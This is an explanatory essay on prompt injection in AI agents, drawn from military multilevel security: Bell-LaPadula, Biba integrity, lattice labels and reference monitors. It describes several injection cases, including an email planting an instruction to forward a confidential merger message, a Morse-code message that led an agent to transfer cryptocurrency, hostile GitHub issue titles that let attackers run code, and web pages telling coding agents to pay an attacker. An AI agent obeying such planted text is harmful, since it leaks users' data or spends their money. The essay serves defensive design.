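# Lessons from military multilevel security for separating trusted and untrusted content in AI agents

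## Classified files on shared computers and untrusted text in AI agents

Multilevel security (MLS) means handling data of several classifications on one computer system while keeping each item from people not cleared for it. The US military began working on the problem in the late 1960s, and the Department of Defense spent several billion dollars researching it between about 1980 and 2005. The work produced rules for where information may flow, mechanisms for enforcing them, and long experience of what happens when people work under them.

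An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and continues until the task is done. The tools might search a mailbox, run a command or make a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and a sentence in a web page or an email can change what the agent does next. Since 2023, agent designers have borrowed from the military work to prevent this. In both settings, a program with wide access handles material from someone who should not have that access. How much of the older work is useful depends on how similar the two settings are.

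### Levels, clearances and shared machines

The American classification scheme dates from March 1940, when President Roosevelt signed an order that let officials mark information Restricted, Confidential or Secret. Truman later added Top Secret. Originally, Secret covered information whose compromise could cost lives, and Top Secret information whose compromise could cost many. A classification belongs to a document. A clearance belongs to a person, and the government grants it after an investigation: a check of FBI fingerprint files for Secret; an interview, a review of past employment and often a polygraph for Top Secret. People may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its classification. (Confidential, with a capital, is the name of one level. Data at any level above Unclassified is confidential in the ordinary sense, open to some readers and closed to others.)

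A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read every file at that level. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, an overview from 2005, gives the example of Janet, who holds a Secret clearance for her work on a cryptographic device. She may read Secret papers about that device but not Secret papers about spy satellites, because she has no need to know what is in them. Agencies also attach codewords, called compartments, to some documents, and a reader must hold every codeword on a document as well as the clearance. For example, someone with a Top Secret clearance and the codeword Ace cannot open a Secret file marked Bar.

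Guards and locked rooms could enforce all this for paper, but enforcing it on computers was awkward. Paul Karger, who worked for the Air Force at the time, described logging off from a Confidential system, walking across the yard to a different hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. Sites that could not afford a machine for each level ran the levels in turn on one machine, purging its memory in between and worrying about what the purge had missed. In *Computer Security* (1979), Schell, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes another approach, which was to clear every user for everything on the machine and treat all output as having the highest classification until someone reviewed it by hand. He thought this was a poor solution because the reviewer was unlikely to notice a secret buried in a pile of printout, and the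 more people the Air Force cleared, the more likely it was to clear the wrong one.

The military wanted a computer that would keep classification levels separate by itself while people with different clearances used it at the same time. The main obstacle was the Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly doing something its user would not have chosen. In Cryptosmith's example, an attacker writes a macro (a small program embedded in a word-processing document), stores the document in a Confidential file and asks a user with a Top Secret clearance to look at it. When the user opens the document, the macro copies the user's Top Secret files into a Confidential file that the attacker can read. The user has broken no rule, and ordinary file permissions don't prevent this because the macro runs with the user's permissions.

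The worry became urgent when the Pentagon learned that its World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) was vulnerable to Trojan horses. As a result, only people with a Top Secret clearance could use the system, which was inconvenient because it was meant to serve commanders everywhere. In 1972, a government study by James Anderson proposed enforcing security in one small component that experts could verify. Rules that applied to programs as well as people followed a year later.

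Schell had seen how weak the alternatives were. He served on "tiger teams", groups of authorised attackers who tried to break into supposedly secure computers, and in every test he joined, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One installation relied on programs to separate classified jobs from unclassified ones. Starting from an unclassified job, the team got into the operating system and rewrote those programs to keep a hidden copy of classified work, which a later unclassified job collected. Honeywell corrected every flaw the team had reported in Multics, the best-designed system Schell had met, but the team got in again through a hole the corrections had opened.

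### How hostile text gets into an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes an agent as a model that acts on computer systems for a user by calling tools in a loop. Suppose an office worker asks such an agent to read their three newest emails, create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting, and tell their manager.

One of the emails is from the company's lawyers about a planned merger. It is confidential, and the manager is not allowed to read it. Another is from a colleague who wants to meet on Thursday at ten. The last is from outside the company. It looks like a newsletter, but it contains an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to forward the lawyers' email to an outside address. The agent then works as follows.

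1. The program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. At the start this holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the worker's request.
2. The model produces a tool call: fetch the three newest emails.
3. The program, which is ordinary code, runs the call with the worker's access to the mailbox.
4. The program adds the result, the full text of all three emails, to the context and runs the model again.
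5. The model produces the next call, perhaps to create the event on Thursday. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer in place of a call.

The danger arises when the program adds the emails to the context. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the worker's request and the newsletter are all part of that sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also just input to the prediction, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

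David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never run that text. David C points out that a model has no such separation, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a comparable cure for prompt injection.

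Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The office assistant has all three. Willison also lists successful attacks since 2023 on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Closing the route stops that particular theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions.

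A simple ban on acting on anything found in a tool result would make agents useless. When the colleague's email asks for a meeting, the worker wants the agent to act on it. Similarly, Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is told to summarise a bug report, discovers that the bug depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents have poor means of establishing where text came from.

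Two incidents from 2026 show the damage such attacks can do. In May an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate it. The decoded text was an order to transfer 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. Bankrbot, an agent connected to a wallet, treated Grok's translation as a valid command and made the transfer. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, reports that about 80% of the money was returned after DRB holders identified the attacker. Grok had translated the message correctly. The mistake was to let Grok's output control a wallet when that output could contain a stranger's instructions.

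The other incident concerned Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers set up Anthropic's model Claude to answer new bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the report's title went straight into the model's context, and the model could run commands. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* showed that a hostile title could get the model to run an attacker's code, and that the attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, received no useful reply and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the automated workflow that day but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent.

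The Hacker News (2026) reports that developers downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is not malicious, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. It is also not certain that the token leaked through a bug report. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project. He later found signs that somebody else had tampered with the real project around the start of February. He considered the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

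### The spy and the stranger

Military planners planned for a patient, well-funded enemy. A foreign agent might take a job at a software company and hide a few lines of code in a product that the Pentagon would later buy. Schell's tiger team tried something similar on Multics. It inserted a secret way past the security checks into the manufacturer's master copy of the operating system, using fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000. The manufacturer could not find them even after learning that they existed and how they worked, and sent them to every customer. This attacker controls code, but he also needs skill, a way to get the code onto the machine, and a path for sending the secrets it finds back to him.

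An attacker may need only to place text where an AI agent will read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. The attackers raised their pages in search rankings and hid instructions in parts of the page that people never see. One page, disguised as software documentation, contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with payment going to the attacker's wallet. Criminals are not the only source of such text. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as a measure against abuse, and has promised to stop.

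A model that has read hostile text is like a Trojan horse in a program run by a cleared user. Both can use the user's access to carry out an attacker's instructions, even though the user has done nothing wrong. The closest parallel to the model is a macro in a document from a less trusted source, because the macro's instructions run with the reader's permissions when the reader opens the document. Designers in both fields therefore have to plan for the possibility that an attacker already controls the component with all the access.

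The match is imperfect. A Trojan horse is in the program before it starts, so an inspector could in principle find it beforehand. An agent may be harmless when it fetches the emails and become harmful after reading them. A Trojan horse also does what its code specifies every time, whereas a model follows planted instructions only sometimes. When Zscaler ran its own agent against the fake documentation with 26 different models, four of them made the payment. That failure rate offers less protection than it might seem, because an attacker can easily put up another page.

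The larger difference is that the military mainly feared secrets flowing out, while agents must also stop hostile text from flowing in and steering their actions. Schell did imagine an enemy breaking into the computers that aim nuclear missiles and pointing the missiles at worthless targets, but the rules the Pentagon adopted were about leaks. Bankrbot's attacker wanted a transfer, not secrets. In the office example, the newsletter's author wants the agent to send out the merger email, but could as easily have had it put a false meeting in the calendar. A leak can also happen without an attacker, if the agent summarises all three emails for the manager. To avoid both kinds of harm, an agent has to track who is allowed to read each piece of text and who could have influenced it.

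### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Researchers who propose a defence for agents usually test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. The original version has 97 user tasks, much like the one with the three emails, and a list of attacker's goals for each setting, such as sending money to a given account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each, the software plants the attack in something the agent will read while doing its task, and ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened. The benchmark reports three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks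 that reach their goal. They have to be read together, because an agent that refused every task would also block every attack. The standard attacks use fixed wording, so a success rate near zero is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who studies it and rewrites the text to suit. The security check also looks only for the attacker's goal, so an agent that told the manager about the merger without any attacker's instruction would pass.

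## Labels and the rules for where information may flow

A label on a piece of data records who may read the data and who may have influenced it. The military work produced one set of label rules to protect secrets and another to guard against sabotage, and agent designers have borrowed both.

### No reading up, no writing down

The secrecy rules come from two researchers at MITRE, a research corporation working for the Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described a general model of a computer in which "security" and "compromise" had precise meanings. As the model developed, it came to rest on two rules:

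- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

*The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model's rules in modern notation. A person has a fixed clearance and works at a current level at or below it. If a program running at level p reads file a and writes file b, the rules require level(a) ≤ p and p ≤ level(b), so level(a) ≤ level(b). Whatever the program does internally, it can only move information to the same level or a higher one. For one level to be at least as high as another, it must also include all the other's codewords. A Top Secret file marked Ace and a Secret file marked Bar are therefore not comparable, because neither has all the other's codewords, and information may not flow between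 them in either direction.

The ban on reading up applied an old rule for paper documents to computers, but the ban on writing down was new and makes sense only for programs. People with Secret clearances write unclassified letters all the time, and the government trusts them to leave the secrets out. Nobody can trust a program that might contain a Trojan horse to do the same. Bell and LaPadula, as quoted by Rushby, worried that a malicious program would copy classified information into a container with a lower label.

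*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read his file PRIVATE. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, which contains a Trojan horse that quietly copies PRIVATE into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it. As with the macro that copied Top Secret files, ordinary file permissions do not prevent this. Suppose that Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, Harry has none, and PRIVATE is a Secret file. If Dick runs the editor in a Secret session, the copy is also Secret and Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs it in an unclassified session, the editor cannot open PRIVATE. The Trojan horse still runs in both sessions, but it cannot pass the contents of PRIVATE to Harry. Dick can still write an unclassified letter if he first logs in at the unclassified level.

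The protection works only between levels. If Harry also had a Secret clearance, he could read the copy.

### What the secrecy rules let through

These rules let information flow up, including hostile information. An unclassified program may write to a Secret file and could damage it. Some systems prevented this by letting programs write only at their own level, but people with Secret clearances could still run programs that came from lower levels.

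Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student, showed that a virus could come up that way. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program that copied itself into other programs, which would then do the same when somebody ran them. He first demonstrated it in November 1983 on an ordinary Unix machine, hiding it in a new utility that he announced on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, the attack gained every privilege on the machine in under an hour, and in one trial it took under five minutes.

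In July 1984, Cohen tested a virus on a multilevel system, a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules. He had never used that type of computer, and the programmer helping him had not used one in five years. They had a working virus after 18 hours on the machine. It had about 250 lines of code, and it spread from one user to another and from one security level to a higher one. Cohen stresses that it exploited no bugs, since the rules permit this kind of movement. The test used only accounts set up for the experiment, so it showed that such a virus was possible but not how fast it would spread among real users.

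A virus that has spread up to the Secret level can destroy or alter data there. Sending secrets back down is harder because the ban on writing to lower levels blocks the direct route. The virus needs a covert channel instead, which passes information through a mechanism not meant for communication.

The newsletter in the office example takes the same route as Cohen's virus. It is public text from a stranger, and the Bell-LaPadula rules allow it to enter a context that also holds a confidential email about a merger.

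### Biba's rules against sabotage

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba, dealt with the danger of sabotage. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many harmless programs consult, but that military logistics would depend on in a national emergency. Almost anyone should be able to read the database, but very few people should be able to change it. A single security level cannot express both requirements, so Biba gave each file and program an integrity level, separate from its security level, based on how much damage an unauthorised change could do.

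Biba's strict integrity policy reverses the secrecy rules. A program may read only data at least as trusted as itself, and may write only to data no more trusted than itself. The limit on writing stops an untrusted program from overwriting important data directly, which Biba compared to a stranger attacking someone with a knife. The limit on reading stops an important program from using something that has been tampered with, such as a subroutine, which he compared to a stranger poisoning someone's food.

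Prompt injection is poisoning in this sense. The newsletter's author does not edit the agent's instructions, and the damage happens because the agent reads the newsletter.

Biba's rules bar trusted programs from reading untrusted data, even if they never run it, because under those rules running a program counts as a way of reading it. Cohen (1987) argues in *Computer Viruses* that a general-purpose computer could not enforce an exception for data that is read but never run, because the same information can be data to one program and instructions to another. An interpreter, for example, carries out instructions that someone typed into a text file. A language model is an extreme case, since any sentence in its context may affect what it does next.

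Biba also described a looser policy that limits writing but lets programs read anything. Each program must then check for itself whether what it reads is sound. An agent without integrity labels is in this position, and it must leave the checking to a model that an attacker's text can mislead.

### Denning's lattice

Computers often combine files, and the result needs a label too. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the general theory, which has three parts: a set of labels, a relation A → B meaning that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and an operation, the join, that gives the label for anything made from two sources.

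Denning derived the properties of these parts from consistency. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold as well, because otherwise a program could do in two copying steps what it may not do in one. The join of A and B has to satisfy two conditions:

1. Information labelled A and information labelled B may both flow to the join.
2. If A and B may each flow to some label C, then their join may flow to C.

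The join is therefore the least restrictive label that satisfies the restrictions on both sources. In a system that keeps medical and financial records, a report drawing on both gets the label "medical and financial" and may go only where both kinds of information may go. A finite set of labels with these properties, and a lowest label whose information may flow everywhere, forms a lattice. If every operation obeys the flow relation, any sequence of operations does too, so software can check one step at a time without analyzing the whole program in advance.

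Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at 1, anyone who later looks at b learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow. It matters for agents because the newsletter can cause a model to create a calendar entry that contains none of the newsletter's words. The decision to make a tool call therefore needs a label, as well as the data in the call.

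### Combining the two lattices

A system that needs both secrecy and integrity cannot use one scale for both. Sandhu shows that if "higher" means both more secret and more trusted, the secrecy rules let information move only up and the integrity rules let it move only down, so programs can read and write only at their own level. The solution is to give every item two separate labels and invert the integrity scale, putting untrusted above trusted. Information then moves only up on both scales, from public towards confidential and from trusted towards untrusted. With two values on each scale, there are four possible combinations.

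| Label | Example | Where it may flow |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | The worker's request | Anywhere |
| Trusted and confidential | The lawyers' email about the merger | Places labelled confidential, trusted or not |
| Untrusted and public | The newsletter | Places labelled untrusted, public or not |
| Untrusted and confidential | A summary of both emails | Only places with the same label |

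The merger email and the newsletter are not comparable, so neither may flow to a place with the other's label. Their join is the last row, untrusted and confidential. That label is the top of the lattice, which means its data is the most restricted, not the most valuable.

Under the secrecy rules, people working at a high level cannot write programs for people below them, so the programmers whose work everyone relies on must work at the lowest security level. Cohen thought this seemed contradictory. Separate scales for secrecy and trust resolve the apparent contradiction, because those programs can be both public and trusted, which puts them in the bottom row of the lattice. Agent designers usually put the developer's instructions and the user's request there too, because everything the agent does may depend on them.

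### Two checks before a tool call

Information-flow control means attaching labels to data, carrying them through a computation and checking them before the system releases data or takes an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents. In the paper, a confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read something. When two sources are combined, the label of the result, called the join, keeps only the names on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Bob and Cara may read a text made from both. For integrity, the join is trusted only if both sources are trusted.

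It is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer. In the basic design, the program therefore gives the answer the join of everything in the context. When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks it before running it:

1. The integrity check applies to consequential calls, such as sending a message or making a payment. The decision to call the tool and all the arguments (the values passed to it) must be trusted.
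2. The confidentiality check applies to anything the call sends. Every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers of every argument.

Let d be the label of the decision, a₁ to aₙ the labels of the arguments, and R the set of recipients. The integrity check requires the join of d, a₁, …, aₙ to be trusted. The confidentiality check requires R ⊆ readers(aᵢ) for each argument the call sends.

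The office assistant must read three emails, add any meeting to the calendar and tell the manager. Suppose the company labels mail from its own staff as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted. The lawyers' email may go only to the worker and the lawyers, and the colleague's email may go to anyone on the staff. The context's label changes as each item enters it.

| Item entering the context | Label of the item | Label of the context afterwards |
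|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the worker's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| Lawyers' email | Trusted; worker and lawyers | Trusted; worker and lawyers |
| Colleague's email | Trusted; all staff | Trusted; worker and lawyers |
| Newsletter | Untrusted; anyone may read | Untrusted; worker and lawyers |

The call that fetches the emails causes no problem, because the model proposes it when the context holds only the instructions and the request, and the call sends nothing to anyone new. Once the emails are in the context, every later call has the label in the last line. This example assumes that only the worker can see the calendar.

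| Call the model might propose | Integrity check | Confidentiality check |
|---|---|---|
| Add Thursday's meeting to the calendar | Blocks | Allows |
| Add a false meeting planted by the newsletter | Blocks | Allows |
| Tell the manager about Thursday's meeting | Blocks | Blocks |
| Send the manager a summary of all three emails | Blocks | Blocks |
| Forward the merger email to the outside address | Blocks | Blocks |

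If the third email had come from a colleague instead of an outsider, the context would have stayed trusted and the integrity check would have allowed all of these calls. The confidentiality check would have had the same results as before, so the agent would have added the meeting to the calendar but still could not have messaged the manager.

The two checks stop the theft, the false meeting and the accidental leak to the manager, but they also block the two useful calls the assistant was meant to make. The real meeting gets the same label as the false one, because the model proposed both after reading the newsletter. The message to the manager might say only "meeting on Thursday at ten", but the program blocks it because the merger email was in the context when the model wrote the message. If the model had seen only the colleague's email, the context would have been trusted and open to all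 staff, and both calls would have passed. For this reason, FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues built, keeps restricted data out of the context where it can.

Some calls, such as web searches, send data out less obviously. A search passes the query to an outside server, and Costa and colleagues point out that it may have effects the public can observe. The agent's program should treat a search as a message anyone could read, so the confidentiality check would block it once the merger email is in the context.

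### Integrity comes first for agents

Bell and LaPadula began with secrecy, and Biba's integrity rules came later. Integrity matters more for agents, because separating instructions from tool output is mainly about controlling what may influence a decision. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality check alone does not prevent prompt injection. It only limits what an attacker can achieve. The check would not stop the false calendar entry, for example, because the entry reveals no information.

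The ban on reading up also matters less here than it did on a military computer, because the assistant uses the worker's own account, and the mail server already blocks that account from reading other people's mail. Most of the danger comes from what the agent does after reading.

The confidentiality check is still worth having, because models make mistakes even when everything they read is trusted. An agent might misunderstand the request and send the manager the merger email with no attacker involved. A system with only the integrity check would allow this, on the assumption that a disclosure decided on trusted data is deliberate. The confidentiality check also helps when data is mislabelled. If the newsletter were labelled as trusted, the integrity check would let the agent forward the merger email, but the confidentiality check would still block it because the outside address is not among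 the email's permitted readers.

How strict the integrity check should be depends on the argument being checked. A company might require the choice of tool and the recipient to come from trusted data but let the body of a message contain text from the web. Otherwise, an agent could never send anyone the results of a web search. The same allowance would be dangerous for other arguments, such as a bank account number. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, as its user asked. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can choose the right steps, follow no planted instructions, and still pay the attacker.

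Their own system, SPA, applies both kinds of check to a complete plan before the agent runs any tool. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced the success rate of a standard attack to zero. They also cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks, such as paying a legitimate invoice, use untrusted data to decide something important. This large drop comes from applying Biba's rule as written to work that often depends on what outsiders send.

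### Where text came from and whether it is true

In an agent, a trusted label records only who could have influenced the text, so a statement with that label can still be wrong. MITRE's report compares integrity in a computer with integrity in a person, who behaves consistently by some standard that may be good or bad.

Suppose the newsletter contains no instructions, only the false statement that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday. The worker asks the agent for a summary, which repeats the claim. Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as inconsequential by default, so neither check applies, and the worker misses the meeting. The program could warn the worker that the summary includes untrusted mail, but it could not identify which sentence was false.

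Text labeled as trusted can also be hostile. If the colleague forwards the newsletter, a system that labels mail by its sender will trust the whole message, including the planted instruction. It will also trust messages from an attacker who takes over the colleague's account. Biba proved that under strict integrity no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. But according to MITRE's report, the policy's protection is only as good as the assignment of levels.

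### Who assigns the labels

Assigning labels was difficult even for a government that could order its staff to use them. Besides the classified levels, US agencies used more than 50 different markings for information that was neither classified nor public, such as For Official Use Only and Law Enforcement Sensitive. Some agencies invented their own without consulting anyone. Civilian documents marked Confidential reached the National Archives, where the word meant a national security classification. The government has since adopted a single scheme, Controlled Unclassified Information, but the change was still incomplete in 2020, after more than a decade.

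The person who marked a government document usually worked for the government, but the author of a hostile email has no reason to label it honestly. An agent's software therefore has to infer the label from how the text arrived.

One approach is to label the tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a system for agents that connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The tool's developer or the administrator states whether the tool reads confidential data and whether it writes to confidential places. Every call passes through a gateway program that tracks the session's security level.

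Ntousakis tests the idea on an attack against GitHub's official server for the protocol. A user asks an agent to handle the open issues in a public repository. One issue contains instructions for the agent to look through all the author's repositories and add what it learns about the author to a public file. Once the agent has read the public issue, SAMOS treats the session as public and blocks it from reading a private repository. That prevents the theft, but the labels cover only confidentiality, so a hostile issue could still cause the agent to put false information in the public file.

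A single label per tool is also inadequate when a tool returns data that needs different labels. GitHub's tool for reading files, for example, opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either changing it to return a label with each file or splitting it into two tools. An email tool has the same problem, since one call returns the merger email, the colleague's message and the newsletter.

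Costa and colleagues allow a label on the whole result, on each field, or on anything in between. Separate labels for fields are useful in an email, for example, because the receiving mail server records the arrival time while the sender writes the subject and body. Short fields need labels too. In the attack Khan demonstrated on Cline's bug-report agent, the hostile text was in the title.

Finer labels take more work to assign. The number in use may stay manageable within one organisation. Sandhu cites a lattice based on military practice whose four levels and eight categories allowed 1,024 labels, but only 21 were used. Agents, however, connect to tools from many developers with no common authority. That looks more like the period when there were 50 markings, and Ntousakis acknowledges that labelling by hand may be inconsistent between installations.

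Researchers disagree on how to label tool descriptions, which tell a model what each tool does. Costa and colleagues assume that they are trusted. Girrens and Wang treat them as a possible attack, because a malicious developer can write a description that steers the model before it calls any tool. If the descriptions are untrusted, the context is untrusted from the start, and a strict integrity check blocks every consequential call. SPA therefore has an optional mode in which the model plans without seeing the descriptions.

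## Enforcing the rules outside the program that might be subverted

Labels protect a system only if some component checks them against the rules and refuses calls that break those rules. In an agent, that component could be the model, which developers can train to distrust text from tools, or ordinary code that the model cannot change. Military designers had to decide where to put a similar check when any program on the machine might contain a Trojan horse.

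### Users who rewrote the operating system

Marvin Schaefer, who later helped write the Pentagon's standard for secure computers, began working in 1965 on the Q-32, an experimental machine that up to 24 people could use at once. Its hardware did not keep users' programs out of the operating system. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that he and colleagues wrote a program called CANCER, which took over the operating system and rearranged other people's programs in storage to make room for their own. When the staff changed the scheduler to favour interactive jobs, a few users altered it while it was running. The staff then installed programs to monitor the users, but the users found ways to abort or replace those programs.

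Schaefer and his friends only wanted their work to finish sooner, but a spy could have used the same methods. The monitoring programs would have failed against him too, because they ran in memory that the people they monitored could change.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Until the early 1970s, the usual defence was a barrier around the computer and everyone cleared to use it. For *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the Air Force asked a panel to consider a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. A barrier does not stop such a user, so the panel concluded that the defence had to lie in whatever controls the running of programs.

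It proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user or program may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, in the cells. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

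1. Nobody can tamper with it. On the Q-32, users could simply replace the programs that watched them.
2. It checks every attempt. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
3. It is small enough for experts to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

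Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell mainframe. A hardware register, which was a kind of reference monitor, confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The check therefore did not cover everything done on the user's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It also could not protect itself, since several teams had already broken in.

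The panel also explained that if a tiger team fails to break into a system, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends on how good the team was. Schaefer found that a new team usually discovered flaws its predecessors had missed, often of a completely different kind.

Engineers called a working version of the monitor a security kernel. MITRE built an early demonstration for a small computer called the PDP-11/45, with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. According to Schaefer, many researchers repeated, almost as a mantra, that a system would be secure if "the good guys" wrote the kernel, even if the adversary wrote everything else. AI agents face a similar situation, because strangers write part of what the model reads.

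### The Orange Book and SCOMP

Buyers needed a way to tell whether a manufacturer's kernel worked. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, graded computers on their security features and on assurance, meaning the evidence that those features worked. It applied both criteria to the trusted computing base, which is all the parts whose failure could break the security policy. At the upper grades, the base had to be strong enough that most other components could be completely untrusted.

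Schaefer and his fellow drafters kept the requirements practical by modeling each grade on a real system or project. The table lists the models they chose in 1982. Each grade above D includes the requirements of the grades below it.

| Class | Main addition | Model the drafters had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the system failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix |
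| C2 | The system records each person's security-related actions | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and compulsory rules for some users and data | GCOS with added security |
| B2 | The rules cover everything outside the trusted base, which has a clear structure | Multics |
| B3 | The trusted base meets Anderson's requirements and excludes unrelated code | A redesign of Multics |
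| A1 | Formal methods show that the design follows the security policy | Honeywell's SCOMP and three other projects |

A system whose manufacturer added security after building it could receive only one of the lower grades. In such a system the trusted base is spread across most of the software, so evaluators have to rely on testing, which can't be exhaustive for anything so complex. A1 required essentially the same functions as B3 but much stronger evidence that they worked.

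Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to earn an A1 rating. The Department of Defense Computer Security Center found that it met every requirement of the class in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*. The work was slow because the verification tools could not fully process a complex specification, so Honeywell's engineers had to do much of the analysis by hand.

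Even A1 required proof only about the design, not the code. The drafters had planned a class A2 for verified code but dropped it because nobody could yet meet it. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading automatic theorem provers, objected in 1985 that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements it. Others replied that proofs about code are worthless if the design is wrong, so checking the design first finds the most serious flaws for a given amount of effort.

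### The argument for an outside check on agents

The same reasoning, applied to an agent, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any text a model reads may have subverted it.
2. Nobody can rely on a subverted component to enforce a policy.
3. If the policy has to hold during an attack, the check must therefore sit outside the model.

The first premise can be true even if most attacks fail. Most of the models that Zscaler tested did not pay for the fake licence key, but nobody could have identified the few that did by inspecting the models beforehand. The premise is weaker when untrusted input can take only a few forms. Anderson's panel thought that an existing mainframe could hold data at several levels if its users could only query a database, not write programs. A model that receives only a date or a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source is similar to that mainframe, whereas one that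 reads whole emails is more like a computer on which anyone may run a program.

The second premise is almost true by definition for a Trojan horse, but a model can be partly subverted. It might follow a planted instruction to add a calendar entry and still refuse to forward the merger email. That refusal is useful, but an attacker can reword the instruction and try again. Having a second model check the first doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the attacker can address instructions to both if they read the same email.

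The rules should be enforced outside the model if they must hold during an attack. Someone who can tolerate an occasional failure may leave enforcement to the model. An outside check is limited to what it can observe. It can compare a recipient with a list of permitted readers, but it cannot verify that a summary is true.

A check outside the model must also meet Anderson's requirements. Cline's bug-report agent could run commands, and a command can open its own network connection. A check on tool calls would cover the request to run a command but not what the command did afterwards. GCOS had the same flaw, because its check stopped applying when the user's program called the operating system. If an agent can run commands, the operating system must therefore also restrict what those commands can reach.

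### Training models to rank their sources

The main alternative is to make the model itself harder to subvert. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to prioritize instructions by their source. The system message, which the developer writes, ranked highest, followed by user messages and then tool results. OpenAI later ranked developers' instructions separately, below its own system-level instructions.

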